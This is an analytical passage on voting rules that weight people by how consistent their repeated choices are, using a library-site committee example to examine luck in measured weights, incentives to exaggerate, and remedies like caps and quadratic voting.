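A small difference in noise could decide a close vote. Suppose 480 people in a town prefer site A and 520 prefer site B. Everyone has a utility gap of 1, but the noise scale is 0.5 for people who prefer A and 0.6 for people who prefer B. In the logistic model, A's supporters pick A 88% of the time and B's supporters pick B 84% of the time. Averaging gives a total weight of 366 to A and 355 to B, so A wins. The majority loses because its choices are slightly noisier, although its members care just as much. Nobody has shown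 that social groups differ by this amount in repeated choices about public decisions, but a town that adopted stability weights would need to check whether its own groups do.

### Unequal weights by chance

Two people can have the same choice probability and still get very different weights. Someone who picks A 70% of the time has a true stability margin of 0.4. If the committee asks her ten times, the standard error of her measured margin is about 0.29, so results from about 0.1 to 0.7 are typical. With ten answers, only six values are possible:

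| Split of the ten answers | Measured margin | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 0 | 10% |
| 6 to 4 | 0.2 | 24% |
| 7 to 3 | 0.4 | 28% |
| 8 to 2 | 0.6 | 23% |
| 9 to 1 | 0.8 | 12% |
| 10 to 0 | 1 | 3% |

If two members both have p = 0.70, there is a 58% chance that one will get at least twice the other's weight. One member in ten would get no weight.

The committee could argue that the weights are fair because everyone runs the same risk of bad luck. That might be true if it measured stability afresh for every decision, because good and bad luck would tend to even out. But asking everyone ten times is tedious, so a committee would be tempted to measure stability once and keep the weights. A member whose answers happened to split evenly would then lose her influence for years.

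In a large group, these errors mostly cancel out and rarely change the result. But they still give individuals unequal influence, and someone who got a low weight by chance could reasonably object even if her side won. Even after 100 answers, the weight for a person with p = 0.70 typically ranges from about 0.31 to 0.49.

### The incentive to look stable

Suppose a member picks A 70% of the time and, on balance, wants the committee to choose it. Under averaging, she contributes 0.4 to A's total if she answers honestly and 1 if she answers A every time. Exaggerating can only help A, whatever the other members do, so she has a reason to hide her doubts.

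In the library committee, honest answers make B win. The result changes if enough of the members who lean towards A exaggerate.

| Members who always give their usual answer | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.80 | B |
| One of the three who lean towards A | 1.40 | 1.80 | B |
| Two of the three | 2.20 | 1.80 | A |
| All five | 3.00 | 2.00 | A |

If everyone exaggerates, every margin is 1, and averaging becomes a majority vote in which each person backs the option they chose most often. The committee could get the same result from a show of hands, without asking dozens of questions. If it uses the average as the probability in a lottery, people have the same incentive to exaggerate, and the chance of choosing A rises from 38% to 60%.

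The problem would be worse if only some people exaggerated. An honest member who picks A 60% of the time would have a fifth of the weight of an equally uncertain colleague who always answered A. The rule would shift influence from people who admitted their doubts to people who concealed them. Adding log-odds would strengthen the temptation to exaggerate, because that rule sets no limit on the influence a member can gain by being perfectly consistent.

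People won't always exaggerate, however. Suppose a member prefers A on the 70% of days when she cycles and B on the other days. If she answers each time to get the option she wants that day, her answers will still split about 70 to 30.

If she thinks ahead, she will ask which site is better for her overall. That could be B, even though she prefers A on most days, if getting B matters much more to her on the days when she prefers it. She should then always answer B. If everyone reasoned like this, the rule would become a majority vote on what each member thought best overall, which could give a different result from a majority vote on what each member preferred most often.

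Exaggerating also has a downside if each answer has its own consequences. Suppose the committee meets every week and uses that week's answers to choose the room. A member who always asks for room A will sometimes help to choose it when she would rather be in room B. She has no such reason to be honest about a new library, because the town will build it only once.

### Can people fake fine perception?

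Argenziano and Gilboa propose a rule that gives more weight to people who notice smaller differences, and they argue that people would find it hard to gain weight by misrepresenting themselves. Pretending to be less sensitive would reduce a person's weight, and people can't pretend to be more sensitive because they can't respond to differences they don't notice.

This is convincing for a blind test of perception. Suppose we give Hal pairs of unlabelled cups of coffee and ask him which cup in each pair has more sugar. If he can't taste the difference, he will be right about half the time, however much he wants a higher score. We know which cup has more sugar, so we can check his answers.

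The argument doesn't carry over to stability when choosing between two library sites. A member can see which site is which, so to appear stable she only has to remember that she said A last time. Her choice can't be checked against a correct answer, and a preference repeated from memory looks the same as a firm one. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, the average time per choice fell from 20.7 seconds in the first round to 8.1 seconds in the fifth. Some people had probably worked out what they liked, but others may have remembered their earlier answers.

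Asking about many pairs of sites would make individual answers harder to remember, but a member could follow a simple rule instead. If she always picked the site closer to the station, her choices would be perfectly stable without her considering anything else.

The argument also covers only part of Argenziano and Gilboa's theory. In their model, a person may have no preference between two options because she can't tell them apart or because she considers them equally good despite seeing the difference. Only the first kind of indifference is hard to hide. Someone who sees a clear difference between two sites but doesn't mind which one wins can claim to prefer one of them.

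Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a similar problem in their parking example, where Bob, who can walk, could claim that climbing two steps was a huge mental burden. They set aside the general problem of false reports, but note that Bob would gain nothing unless other people believed him. This protects Jim because his colleagues can see that he uses a wheelchair. A committee has no comparable way to see how strongly a member prefers a site.

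### Possible remedies

Argenziano and Gilboa suggest that a planner could ignore what people say and how they behave in tests, and instead assign each person a utility function based on their circumstances. They think societies already do this when they tax rich people at higher rates or provide medical care to the sick. Under this approach, people would have no reason to give false answers to repeated questions, though they might still misrepresent their circumstances. The weights would also no longer depend on stability, and the committee would have to agree on whose circumstances deserved more weight.

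The committee could keep stability weights but cap them. With a cap of 0.4, a member who exaggerated would have twice the weight of an honest member with a margin of 0.2, instead of five times as much. Exaggeration could still change the result. B would win by 0.8 to 0.6 if everyone answered honestly, but A would win by 1.2 to 0.8 if everyone exaggerated. A lower cap would limit manipulation only by reducing the effect of stability. At 0.2, members would gain nothing by exaggerating, but all five would have the same weight.

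The committee could also measure stability on questions where members have nothing to gain, such as choices between imaginary sites in another town. But once members know that these answers determine their weights, they have a reason to exaggerate their stability. They may do so even more readily than with real choices, because they lose nothing by always choosing the same imaginary site. The committee could keep the purpose secret, but probably only once, and members might reasonably feel deceived.

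Even honest answers to such questions might not help, because a member's stability on one pair of sites may be a poor predictor of her stability on another. An average over many unrelated questions would better measure her general carefulness or her noise scale, but those are the parts of stability least related to how much she cares about the new library.

The committee could instead use quadratic voting, in which each member has a budget of credits to spend on extra influence. Casting v votes on a question takes v² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. A member with 100 credits could cast ten votes on one question or five on each of four questions.

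Quadratic voting discourages exaggeration because each further vote costs more than the last. Suppose each vote for A is worth 4 credits to a member. Her first vote costs 1 credit, her second 3 and her third 5, so she buys two. If each vote were worth 8 credits to her, she would buy four, because the fourth costs 7 and the fifth costs 9. Someone who cares twice as much therefore casts twice as many votes. If the first member bought four votes to look more committed, the last two would cost her 12 credits but be worth only 8 to her.

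This calculation doesn't depend on stability. A member who has always mildly preferred B would buy few votes, while one who wavered for weeks before settling on A could buy many. Quadratic voting is therefore an alternative to stability weights and doesn't make them harder to manipulate.

Quadratic voting also has problems. If people pay with money, the rich can afford more votes. If everyone gets the same number of credits, a member's influence over the library depends on which other questions come up and how much she cares about them. In a small committee, the number of votes she casts may also depend on how close she expects the result to be. And members can use fewer credits by working together. One member needs 16 credits to cast four votes, but if she casts one and persuades three colleagues who don't mind which site wins to cast one each for her site, the four votes take only 4 credits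 in total.
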